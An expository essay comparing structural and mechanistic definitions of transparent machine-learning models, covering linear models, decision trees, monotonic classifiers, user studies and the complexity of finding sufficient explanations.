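# What makes a model transparent: structural constraints or a known mechanism

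## Two definitions of a transparent model

In machine learning, a transparent model is one that people can understand. Its opposite is a black box, a model whose workings its users, and often its builders, cannot follow. Lenders, hospitals and courts use models to estimate whether a borrower will default, a patient will die or a defendant will be arrested again. The people affected by those estimates have an interest in understanding them, as do the engineers and regulators who check them. Researchers broadly agree on this much, but they disagree about what a person has to understand.

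Under the structural definition, a model is transparent when it obeys constraints that people can understand and rely on, for example that more debt never raises a credit score. Under the mechanistic definition, a model is transparent when people understand how it computes its outputs. The two definitions often apply to the same models, such as a short points table that a doctor adds up by hand. But a neural network with a million weights can obey the debt constraint without anyone knowing how it computes a score.

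### A function and the procedure that computes it

A trained model is a function because it assigns one output to every possible input. It is also a procedure, the series of calculations a computer uses to get from input to output. Logicians have long distinguished the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) contrasts functions as sets of input-output pairs with functions as rules. For example, adding 1 to a number and adding 2 then subtracting 1 are different rules that produce the same pairs.

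The function max(a, b), which returns the larger of two numbers, is small enough to show why this matters. One procedure compares a with b and returns whichever is larger. Another makes no comparison between them and computes

(a + b + |a − b|)/2,

where |a − b| is the distance between the two numbers. If a is the larger, |a − b| equals a − b, the b's cancel and the formula gives 2a/2 = a. If b is the larger, the a's cancel and b remains. For 3 and 5 the sum is 3 + 5 + 2 = 10, and half of that is 5.

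The function is monotonic: raising a, with b held fixed, never lowers the output. Someone who knows this can rely on it whichever procedure the computer runs. It is easy to see in the comparing procedure but harder in the formula. While a is below b, raising a by 1 raises a + b by 1 and lowers |a − b| by 1, and the total stays the same only because these changes cancel. A person who inspected the parts one at a time would see one of them fall, and might reasonably doubt that the whole was monotonic.

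The procedures also fail on different inputs. Standard 64-bit computer arithmetic cannot represent numbers above about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. If a and b are both 10³⁰⁸, the comparison returns 10³⁰⁸, but the formula adds them first, overflows and returns infinity. Anyone who knows the procedure can find this fault, but it can't be inferred from the fact that max is monotonic.

### Rudin's structural definition

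The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed the structural definition while arguing against black boxes in medicine and criminal justice. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or follows what people know about the structure of the domain. Her examples include monotonicity, additivity, causality and physical constraints. For tabular data she often adds sparsity, arguing that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. She thinks no single definition can serve all purposes, because a constraint that helps in one domain may be useless in another. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) ask in *Interpretable Machine Learning* whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

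The same survey shows how a constraint enters a model. Training searches a class of functions f for the one that minimises

(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f).

The loss measures the model's errors on n training examples zᵢ. The penalty might count the leaves of a decision tree, and the number C sets how much accuracy the builder will give up for a smaller tree. The hard constraint excludes some models, such as any in which predicted risk falls with age. With this approach, the builder chooses the kind of transparency before training rather than having to discover it afterwards.

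Rudin uses the word "interpretable" and treats interpretability as a matter of degree. Her spectrum runs from lightly constrained models, such as one forced to increase as one variable increases, to fully transparent models, in which people understand how all the variables jointly relate to each other. A network whose only constraint is monotonicity is therefore at the lightly constrained end. For tabular data, Rudin and colleagues generally prefer a model whose full calculations people can understand to one that only makes sensible predictions.

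Rudin's case against post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, also depends on mechanism. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data sets she has worked with, so a second model that used race could match most of the predictions. An explanation based on that second model ("this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black") would still misdescribe what the first model computes. The structural definition is only the part of Rudin's view that can stand without a known mechanism, so it needs testing separately.

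### Lipton's mechanistic definition

Two years earlier, Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had tied transparency to "some sense of understanding the mechanism by which the model works". He considered understanding of the whole model, of its parts and of its training algorithm.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. It requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but human patience does not vary much, so Lipton concluded that a linear model with a very large number of inputs, or a deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Whether a person can simulate a tree also depends on whether the task is to follow one case or to understand the whole tree. A full tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions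 has 1,024 leaves, but any one case needs only ten answers.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state. For example, a node in a tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. This requirement disqualifies models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs, however simple their arithmetic. Even when a model seems to meet it, a reader can be misled by interpreting a weight on its own. Lipton noted that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

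Algorithmic transparency is about training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but they had no comparable guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote. This kind of transparency fits the mechanistic definition less well, because a person can know exactly how training works without knowing how the finished model turns an input into an output. Later authors have used the term in a sense closer to the mechanistic one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, keeps all of Lipton's categories but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be examined.

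Lipton pointed out that human beings are opaque by any of these standards. Researchers can at least inspect the inside of a neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability, the field that attempts this, as studying a model's internal computations as well as its behaviour. But according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

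### Monotonic, additive and sparse

Let f be the function that a model computes and x₁, …, xₚ its inputs.

The function f is monotonic (here, increasing) in xᵢ if increasing xᵢ, with every other input held fixed, never lowers the output. A function that ignores xᵢ is therefore monotonic in it too. For smooth f, this is equivalent to the condition in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) that the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is at least zero everywhere. One of the paper's examples is that a higher dose should not lower predicted toxicity.

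The function is additive if it has the form

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

with a constant β₀ and a separate contribution from each input. A taxi fare with one charge for distance and another for waiting time is additive. The effect of changing one input then never depends on the others, and by that test max(a, b) fails: raising a from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output when b is 0 and nothing when b is 1. Many statistical models are additive only on a transformed scale. They add up contributions and then convert the total into a probability.

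"Sparse" has two meanings. A model is sparse in its inputs if f depends on only a few of x₁, …, xₚ, as when a risk score uses five of the seventy variables in a patient's record. It is sparse in its weights if only a few of its parameters are non-zero. For a linear model, f(x) = λ₁x₁ + … + λₚxₚ, the number of inputs used equals the number of non-zero λ's. For a neural network the two numbers can differ greatly, because a network can use only three inputs and still have a million non-zero weights.

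Rudin and colleagues reproduce a screening score for obstructive sleep apnoea that has all these properties. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 if it is at least 40. Women lose 6 points. Anyone with more than 1 point screens positive. A woman of 62 with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4 and goes on to a clinic; without the hypertension she would score 0. The score is a sum with five non-zero weights, and it never falls as body mass index rises, because both thresholds add points. A doctor can also work it out in a few seconds, so it passes Lipton's test of simulatability.

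### Input-output constraints and constraints on form

Models that both definitions classify the same way cannot show how the definitions differ. It helps to consider what would happen if an engineer replaced a model's procedure with a different one that gave the same output on every input. An input-output constraint, such as dependence on a few inputs, would survive the replacement. So would monotonicity, as the two procedures for max show. A constraint on form, such as shortness, might not, because an enormous network can give the same outputs as a three-line rule list.

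Rudin's list mixes the two kinds. Monotonicity and physical constraints such as a ban on negative concentrations restrict only the relation between inputs and outputs. A preference for models with few non-zero weights restricts the calculation. Additivity falls between the two. Whether a function equals a sum of separate contributions does not depend on how a computer evaluates it, but a reader benefits most when the model computes those contributions one by one and someone can plot them. Causality is the hardest to place because it involves a claim about the world that can't be verified from the function or the procedure.

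The two definitions conflict less over constraints on form, because a person can usually follow a tree shallow enough to meet a strict limit on depth. They conflict sharply over input-output constraints, such as a rule that more debt never raises a credit score. The argument for the structural definition is that such a guarantee is valuable because people can use it without following the calculation. Krasnov and colleagues add that a constraint built into the model still holds for inputs unlike the training data. The argument against it is that the guarantee leaves almost everything else about the model open. Infinitely many functions satisfy the debt rule, and knowing that a model computes one of them does not reveal which. The underlying disagreement is over whether understanding a model means being able to rely on it in some stated respect or being able to say how it reached its answer.

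Builders often enforce an input-output constraint by restricting the model's form. Krasnov and colleagues keep the scaling weights in their network positive and allow only increasing functions on its connections. A chain of increasing functions is itself increasing, so the whole network must be monotonic whatever it learns from the data. This is a proof about the mechanism, but one can follow it without knowing what the trained network does with its inputs. The restriction also isn't necessary for monotonicity. The formula for max contains a part that sometimes falls as the input a rises, yet max is monotonic.

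### Other meanings of the same words

Philosophers use some of this vocabulary differently. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) defines functional transparency as knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency as knowing how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency as knowing what happened in a particular run, with particular hardware and data. For max, these would be knowing that the program uses the formula, knowing how its lines of code do so, and knowing that the sum overflowed on this machine with these two numbers.

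Each kind of transparency can occur without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, implemented one model in two standard software packages. By comparing the results, they found coding errors that knowledge of the algorithm alone would not have exposed. When cosmic rays flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope, even perfect knowledge of the code does not help. With a small neural network, a person may be able to trace every neuron's response and still not know what algorithm the network has learned. Creel objects to Lipton's simulatability for a related reason. Stepping from one input to one output is not enough, because a program may have one easy path, such as an immediate error message, and be impenetrable everywhere else.

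All of this is knowledge of the procedure, so Creel's "structural transparency" belongs with the mechanistic definition despite its name. Her "functional transparency" does too, because it is knowledge of the algorithm, and two programs for max can compute the same function by different algorithms. Krasnov and colleagues instead use "functional transparency" for designs that fix the sign of each input's effect, which is almost exactly the structural definition. The philosopher Tim Räz uses "functional interpretability" for a person's understanding of the function itself.

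A definition from physics shows how unsettled the terms remain. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability as a model's structural transparency, meaning the ability to understand or approximate its inner workings. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is equally interpretable whatever value the gravitational constant takes, because its form stays the same. Their definition resembles Lipton's but isn't restricted to mechanistic interpretability. It also covers whether people can query the model, whether its code and parameters are public, whether its training is documented and whether others could retrain it. They define explainability as the further step of connecting that understanding to domain knowledge.

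Under this scheme, seeing that the model obeys the rule about debt and credit scores is interpretability, while recognising that the rule matches what lenders know about borrowers is explainability. Rudin groups the two together. Gambhir and colleagues call it an open question whether their definitions are good.

The word "transparent" is therefore of little use until someone applies it to a particular model. For each model, we can ask whether it meets each definition and what a person can do as a result. A borrower may want to know whether paying off a debt could lower her score, while an engineer may have to find out why the score is wrong.

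## Linear models and decision trees

Researchers call linear models and decision trees transparent more often than any other models, usually without saying which definition they mean. The definition matters even for these simple models, because a model can be monotonic or easy to work through by hand without being both.

### A short tree and a long sum

A decision tree might rate a patient's risk from age alone. If the patient is under 5, it rates the risk high. Otherwise, it rates the risk low for patients under 65 and high for those 65 or older. A doctor needs at most two comparisons to reach any rating and can keep the whole tree in her head, so it passes Lipton's test of simulatability. But it is not monotonic in age, because the rating falls at 5 and rises again at 65.

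Now take a linear model with 500 inputs,

f(x) = β + w₁x₁ + … + w₅₀₀x₅₀₀.

Raising xᵢ by 1 changes the output by wᵢ, whatever the other inputs are. The output therefore rises with xᵢ if wᵢ is positive and falls if wᵢ is negative, so the model is monotonic in every input. A lender who wants the model to follow the debt rule only has to check the sign of one weight. However, computing a prediction by hand takes 500 multiplications and 500 additions. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) allows two seconds for each mental calculation in its simulation of how people use small models of this sort. At that rate, a single prediction would take about 33 minutes.

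Monotonicity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for simulatability. A defender of the structural definition could answer that the tree obeys other constraints, since it uses one input and has three leaves. The tree is easy to simulate because it has so few leaves, and that is a constraint on form. Having a single input would not be enough, because a function of age alone could assign a different rating to every age.

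*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* treats both decision trees and linear models as simulatable, but it applies a different test to each. Trees qualify because the benchmark limits their depth, and linear models qualify because the sign and size of each weight show what its input contributes. Only the first reason concerns how long the calculation takes. The second is closer to what Lipton called decomposability.

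### Räz's functional interpretability

In *ML interpretability*, Tim Räz (2024) looked for what makes both linear models and decision trees easy to understand. He restricted the question to what he calls functional interpretability, understanding the function that a trained model computes. He considered a model's inner workings only where they help someone understand that function, and he set aside how training produces the model and whether the model is right about the world.

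He claims only that this is necessary for understanding a model, not that it is sufficient. Nobody can explain why a model behaves as it does without some idea of what it does. This part also concerns the most people, since a person who wants to challenge a prediction has to know what it was.

In Räz's account, people understand a function to the degree that they grasp it. For example, they might be able to say how changing an input would change the output, or anticipate the function's general shape without calculating. They must understand the function as a whole, not just single predictions.

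People understand a linear model through its constant weights. If the weight on an input is 3, one more unit of that input adds 3 to the output, for every person and at every starting point. Someone who knows how the function behaves in one place therefore knows how it behaves everywhere. Räz points out that only linear functions have this property. The model is also additive, so a reader can consider the inputs one at a time and add up the results.

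Trees don't allow this inference from the local to the global. Knowing that the age tree rates a 30-year-old as low risk tells a reader nothing about a 70-year-old. The function that a tree computes is

f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ),

where the Rᵢ are regions that together cover all possible inputs, cᵢ is the prediction in region Rᵢ, and I equals 1 if x lies in the region and 0 otherwise. In the age tree the regions are the ages under 5, from 5 to 64, and 65 and over. A reader has to take in the whole partition before looking up the values. This is manageable because a tree splits one input at a time, so that the answers on the way to a region also describe it. An arbitrary set of rectangles might have no such short description.

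Räz then looked for a mathematical property of the functions that could explain both cases. Linearity, smoothness, continuity and monotonicity can't, because small trees generally have none of them. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, which give every input the same output. No function is easier to understand, but a constant can't distinguish one borrower from another. He concluded that linear models and trees represent two different paradigms of interpretability.

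The argument rules out the properties he lists, but it doesn't prove that no common property exists. Brevity is an obvious candidate, since a person can write a small tree or a sparse linear model in a line or two. But a description's length depends on the notation, so brevity is hard to treat as a property of the function alone.

Räz also does not think that anyone can rank models on a single scale. A model is generally harder to understand if it is larger or has more inputs, more complicated curves for single inputs, or more interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. These factors trade off against each other. A small tree may involve interactions among several inputs and still be easy to understand, because they take the form of a few yes-or-no decisions. Räz compares this variety to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods, yet it is usually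 clear whether a given proof works. He therefore rejects Lipton's conclusion that interpretability is ill-defined.

### Combining slopes and regions

If there are two paradigms, a model that draws on both might show what unites them. Räz tested this on multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that the statistician Jerome Friedman published in 1991. It builds a function out of hinges. The hinge (x − t)₊ equals x − t when x is above the threshold t, and 0 otherwise; its mirror image (t − x)₊ is non-zero only below the threshold. A MARS-style version of the age model might be

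risk = 0.10 + 0.02 · (5 − age)₊ + 0.01 · (age − 65)₊.

A 2-year-old has a risk of 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16, everyone from 5 to 65 has 0.10, and a 75-year-old has 0.20. The hinges divide the ages into three regions, much as the tree does. Within each region the risk changes at a constant rate, as in a linear model.

MARS chooses the hinges from the data. It starts with a constant and repeatedly adds the pair of terms that most reduces the error, then prunes the terms that contribute least. It can also multiply hinges. The product (age − 65)₊ · (BMI − 30)₊, for example, is non-zero only for patients above both thresholds, so it represents an interaction between age and body mass index. To understand the result, a reader groups the terms by the inputs they contain and plots each group that involves only one or two inputs. Readers interpret generalized additive models, which sum one curve for each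 input, in a similar way, by reading the formula and looking at plots.

Räz considers this only a weak unification. The pruning stage uses a score that balances accuracy against simplicity by penalising extra variables and extra splits. The theory doesn't determine how heavily to penalise one relative to the other, so the builder chooses pragmatically between a more linear model and a more tree-like one.

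### One function written in several ways

Räz set out to study only functions, but he found that people grasp a function through its written form. This complicates both definitions of transparency. A proof that a function obeys some constraint does not give people a form in which they can grasp it, and the form they read may not be the calculation that the computer performs.

A linear neural network illustrates the second problem. Suppose a network has ten inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, one output and no non-linear steps. It has 10,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 1,011,000 weights. An engineer can multiply its weight matrices together to get a linear model with ten weights that gives the same output on every input, apart from rounding. Someone who reads those ten weights knows the function completely without having followed any of the network's steps. She understands it very well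 by Räz's standard, but by Lipton's she can simulate only the ten-weight model, not the network.

The same gap exists for small trees. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) starts with two trees that predict 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. The trees make identical predictions by different procedures, since one tests x₁ first and the other tests x₂ first. If x₁ is missing and x₂ is 0, a person following the x₁-first tree gets stuck at the top, even though the prediction can only be 0.

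The order of the tests also affects which input looks important. A common measure scores each test by how much it reduces impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive cases. Suppose each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. A quarter of cases are positive, so the impurity starts at 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 0.375. The first test classifies half the cases and leaves the other half evenly divided between positive and negative, so the average impurity falls to 0.25, a reduction of 0.125. The second test removes the remaining 0.25. The input tested second therefore appears twice as important, and swapping the order reverses the ranking, even though the function is symmetric in the two inputs.

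In practice, different trees often compute the same function. For several data sets, McTavish and colleagues enumerated all the trees of at most three levels that scored close to the best achievable. For COMPAS, a data set on rearrest after release from prison, they found 12,785 trees on average but only 2,135 different functions. For a data set on whether people would accept a coupon, 666 trees computed 55 functions. An analyst who presents one of these trees as the reasoning behind a decision has often picked one of several equally justified procedures for computing the same function.

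Their remedy is to rewrite each tree as a minimal list of conditions that suffice for each prediction, so that equivalent trees look the same. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, proved that this rewriting can take exponential time on some trees. Unless the software runs deterministically, it can also wrongly report that two equivalent trees differ. They showed that two trees can be compared in polynomial time. One simple way is to check, for every pair of leaves, one from each tree, whether any input could reach both. If one could and the leaves give different predictions, the trees compute different functions. For two trees with eight leaves each, this takes 64 checks.

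Following a path can also be misleading about a single decision. In the x₁-first tree, a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 goes through two tests, but x₂ = 0 alone determines the decision. The set containing only x₂ is therefore a sufficient feature set, meaning that when its features have their actual values, the decision is the same whatever the other inputs are. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that paths can include arbitrarily many unnecessary tests even in trees of the smallest possible size, and reports such redundancy in the example trees of most textbooks.

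A decision can also have more than one minimal sufficient set. When x₁ and x₂ are both 0, either value alone is enough to determine the decision. According to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), the number of these sets for one input can grow exponentially even when the trees stay shallow. A person may therefore be able to simulate a tree and still not know which facts on the path were needed for the decision.

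### Lipton's objections to linear models

Long before these results on trees, Lipton disputed the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks. A linear model may have too many inputs for a person to simulate it, or weights as unstable as the one on flu vaccination. Its inputs may also mean little to anyone. Lipton argued that a linear model often needs features that experts have heavily engineered from the raw data to match a neural network's accuracy, whereas a network that takes in raw measurements at least has inputs that people recognise. He cited his own work with colleagues, in which linear models approached the performance of recurrent neural networks only when they were no longer decomposable.

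Räz replies that having many inputs makes every kind of model harder to understand, not just linear models. It also matters less when the model ignores most of the inputs, as a small tree or a sparse linear model does. He accepts that engineered features and unstable weights are real problems, but he thinks they affect what people can learn about the world with a model rather than whether they understand the model.

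This works well for unstable weights. If the weight on vaccination is positive, a reader can correctly conclude that the model's output rises with vaccination when the other inputs stay fixed, but would be wrong to infer that vaccines cause flu.

The reply is less convincing for engineered features. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, age and age squared, with weights −0.6 and 0.01. The model is linear, and therefore monotonic, in each input. But as a function of age alone, its output, −0.6 · age + 0.01 · age², falls until age 30 and then rises. Neither weight describes what happens as a patient gets older, because age cannot change while its square stays fixed. Whether the constant weights help therefore depends on whether we treat the model as a function of the engineered features or of the facts about the patient, and patients and doctors usually ask about the facts.

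### How well people use simple models

These arguments all depend on assumptions about what people can do with a model once they see it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested some of these assumptions in four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two inputs (bathrooms and square footage) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. Every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction on the typical apartments. Differences between the groups on those apartments therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

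In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw ten practice apartments and then twelve more. For each of the twelve, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions most accurately, as Lipton's idea of simulatability would suggest. Showing all eight weights did not have the same effect, and in a later, unplanned analysis, participants who saw eight weights simulated the model worse than the other groups did, including those who saw no weights.

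Being able to simulate the model did not lead people to use it better. On typical apartments, people who saw a model's two weights followed its predictions no more closely than people given an eight-input model whose workings were hidden. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's predictions instead of adjusting them.

The last two apartments tested whether participants could catch a serious error. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, as much as for 350 extra square feet, and did not account for how few bedrooms there were. They therefore overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who could not. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median gave the same result.

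A third experiment asked 1,000 people to estimate prices before they saw any model, and the disadvantage disappeared. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned some of the 800 participants that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights did worse again, but with it there was no significant difference.

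These findings suggest that showing people a model's mechanism does not automatically help them supervise it, though knowing the mechanism may still be useful. The researchers designed the misleading apartments by looking at the model's weight on bathrooms, and note that this would have been harder with a black box. The participants were also laypeople using one model of house prices, so an engineer looking for faults might benefit where they did not.

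*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also reports different results for simulating a model and judging it, with no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to pick the more accurate of two models.

More recently, Rawshan and colleagues compared linear models with decision trees directly. Their 340 participants predicted the output of a small neural network that classified either wines by quality or mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The researchers gave them a linear model, a tree or a mixture of the two to help, and each of these explanations agreed with the network on 90% of cases. The explanations were post hoc, so the study measures how well people use the two forms, not whether the network was transparent. Another 300 people had failed a comprehension check, which suggests that neither form is obvious to everyone.

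Neither the tree nor the weights worked better in every test. With the explanation in view, participants predicted the mushroom network's output correctly 78.7% of the time using a tree and 65.6% using weights, where guessing would give 50%. When they had to rely on memory, accuracy with the tree fell to 63.9%. For the wine network, accuracy from memory was 72.3% among people who had learned the weights and 63.9% among those who had learned the tree. Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the mushroom data having more non-linear relationships, though the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. The results fit Räz's view that people grasp the two forms in different ways.

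Participants found it harder to change a prediction than to anticipate one. When asked to flip the network's output by changing one attribute of a wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with a tree. A person who wants to know how to get a different decision faces much the same task, and being able to simulate the model may not be enough to solve it.

In preliminary interviews, Rawshan and colleagues also asked 24 students how they reasoned. Some multiplied each value by its weight and roughly added up the results. Others remembered only whether each weight was positive or negative, and judged from the bars on the screen which attributes were high. These students relied mainly on the direction of each effect, which is what monotonicity provides.

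Professionals also differ over which form they want. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), finance staff and AI researchers compared four simplified versions of models for loans and fraud. With every version, 92% to 100% of answers correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction. Finance and risk staff chose what the study calls a directional rule in 57% of their assessments and a points-based form in 29%. AI researchers chose a points-based form in 72% and the directional rule in 18%.

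## What monotonicity guarantees about a classifier

Finance staff who prefer directional rules need each input to move the prediction in the same direction for every customer. A linear model meets this requirement because each weight has a fixed sign. In most other models the inputs interact, and *MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) argues that complex models are hard to interpret because of these interactions.

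Suppose that two inputs, a and b, each range from 0 to 10. In the model a × (b − 5), raising a by 1 adds 5 to the output when b is 10 and subtracts 5 when b is 0, so whether a higher a increases the output depends on b. The inputs also interact in the model a × b, but raising a by 1 changes the output by b, and b is never negative. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez proposed keeping the fixed direction of each effect, as in a linear model, while letting its size vary. They described this as being able to reason about one input independently of the others, but that is true only of the direction, because the size of a's effect still depends on b.

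If a model is monotonic in every input, the guarantee also covers comparisons between people. Suppose Ana is at least as good as Ben on every input. Changing Ben's values to Ana's one at a time never lowers the score, so Ana's score is at least as high as his. A regulator can check this from the two files without inspecting the model. Some lenders now build this property into their neural networks.

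Pairs in which one applicant is better on every input become rare as the number of inputs grows. If n inputs vary continuously and independently, the chance that two random applicants form such a pair is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 1 in 8 for four inputs and 1 in 524,288 for twenty. Real inputs are correlated, which makes such pairs more common, but with many inputs most comparisons still involve a trade-off, and monotonicity doesn't determine which applicant scores higher.

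### Finding the facts that were enough

Monotonicity is more useful for explaining single decisions. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that finds a sufficient feature set for any decision by a monotonic classifier. The algorithm needs only queries, which means running the model on chosen inputs and checking the output class. The classes must have an order, such as reject below accept, and each feature must have a lowest and a highest value. The model must also be monotonic in all of its features. If its output falls as a feature such as debt rises, one can reverse that feature's scale.

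The algorithm starts with every input fixed at the applicant's actual value. It then takes each input in turn, frees it, and queries the classifier twice, once with all the freed inputs at their lowest values and once with all of them at their highest. The input stays free if both queries give the same class; otherwise the algorithm fixes it at its actual value again. The inputs that remain fixed at the end are a sufficient feature set.

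Two queries are enough because monotonicity keeps the class of every combination of the freed inputs between the class at their lowest values and the class at their highest. If those two classes agree, every combination gets the same class. Each input needs only one try, because if freeing it could change the decision when few others were free, it could still do so with more of them free. The final set is therefore minimal, meaning that no input can be dropped from it.

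The age tree from the previous section shows why this depends on monotonicity. For a 3-year-old, the tree would return "high" at both ages 0 and 100, so the algorithm would wrongly treat age as irrelevant, even though the tree classifies a 30-year-old as low risk.

Now take a model that accepts an applicant if 2a + b + c ≥ 20, with inputs from 0 to 10. An applicant with values (9, 5, 4) scores 27 and is successful. Trying the inputs in the order b, c, a gives:

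| Input tried | All free inputs at lowest | All free inputs at highest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | (9, 0, 4) scores 22: accept | (9, 10, 4) scores 32: accept | b stays free |
| c | (9, 0, 0) scores 18: reject | (9, 10, 10) scores 38: accept | c fixed at 4 |
| a | (0, 0, 4) scores 4: reject | (10, 10, 4) scores 34: accept | a fixed at 9 |

The answer is {a, c}: with a at 9 and c at 4 the score is at least 22, whatever b is. But if the algorithm tries c first, the lowest query is (9, 5, 0), which scores 23, so c stays free. Freeing b as well brings the score down to 18, so b has to stay fixed, and the answer is {a, b}. Both sets are correct and equally small, and nothing in the model favours one over the other. A lender who would rather not mention c can put it first in the order and truthfully report that a and b were enough. (Researchers who look for circuits in neural networks face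 a similar choice.)

A companion algorithm finds minimal sets of inputs that could change the decision if they took other values. Marques-Silva and colleagues call these contrastive explanations. For this applicant they are {a} and {b, c}. Each sufficient set must share at least one input with each contrastive set, because otherwise the decision could change while every input in the sufficient set stayed fixed.

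Contrastive sets are often more helpful than sufficient sets after a refusal. An applicant with values (4, 5, 4) scores 17 and fails. Raising a, b or c to 10 would bring her score to 29, 22 or 23 respectively, each enough for acceptance. The only sufficient set for the refusal is therefore {a, b, c}, which she could have guessed. From the contrastive sets {a}, {b} and {c}, she learns that changing one input would be enough, and because the classifier is monotone, she knows the change must be an increase.

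Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their method with Anchor, a popular tool that searches for sets of inputs that almost always give the same decision. Their algorithm needed 24 queries per explanation on bankruptcy risk data and 16 on the Pima diabetes data, while Anchor needed 1,217 and 2,967. Anchor's set did not guarantee the decision in 64.1% of the bankruptcy cases and 18.8% of the diabetes cases. Anchor aims only for an approximate answer, but the exact sets were about as short, averaging 2.0 inputs to Anchor's 2.18 for bankruptcy and 1.27 to Anchor's 1.26 for diabetes. Explanations that need few queries can still be slow if the model is slow to run. For one neural network that predicted cars' fuel consumption, they took 105.92 seconds per case on average, of which 105.90 were spent running the network.

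The diabetes cases had an average of 5.64 minimal sufficient sets each, so multiple answers also occur outside toy examples. As with shallow trees, the number can be very large. Suppose a model accepts whenever at least 10 of 20 yes/no facts are favourable. If all 20 are favourable, any 10 of them form a minimal sufficient set, which gives 184,756 sets. Marques-Silva and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether a decision by a monotonic classifier with N inputs has more than N/2 such sets, so no known method does this quickly in every case. A person can therefore get one correct explanation quickly but may have no practical way to find out how many others exist.

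### The cost without monotonicity

An auditor wants to check that some fixed facts guarantee a decision, whatever the values of 20 other yes/no inputs. If the model is monotonic, she needs two queries. An arbitrary model might give a different decision for just one combination of those inputs, so she would have to try all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

Finding a sufficient set shows a similar gap. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of deleting inputs one by one to work by Leslie Valiant in 1984 and Dana Angluin in 1988. Angluin's version needs at most n queries for a monotonic function of n yes/no inputs. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) reduces this to about k log₂ n, where every case has some set of at most k inputs that guarantees its output. For a successful applicant, the method lists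 the favourable facts and uses binary search to find the shortest run from the start of the list that would secure acceptance even if everything else were unfavourable. The last fact in that run is necessary, so the method keeps it and searches the facts before it in the same way. With 1,000 inputs and k = 5, this takes about 55 queries.

For arbitrary functions, Blanc and colleagues proved that the number of queries must grow at least as fast as 2ᵏ. With 1,000 inputs and k = 30, Gupta and Manoj's method needs about 330 queries on a monotonic function, while 2³⁰ is about a billion.

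Reading a network's weights does not remove the difficulty, so a defender of the mechanistic definition cannot attribute it to relying on queries. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that checking whether a given set is sufficient is co-NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, the standard kind of feed-forward neural network. No known method is fast on every such network, even with all the weights available. For decision trees and for single-layer perceptrons, which are linear models with a threshold, the check takes only polynomial time. These are worst-case results, and a particular network might be easier. In practice, though, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reported that exact explanation did not scale to neural networks, and listed monotonic classifiers among the tractable cases.

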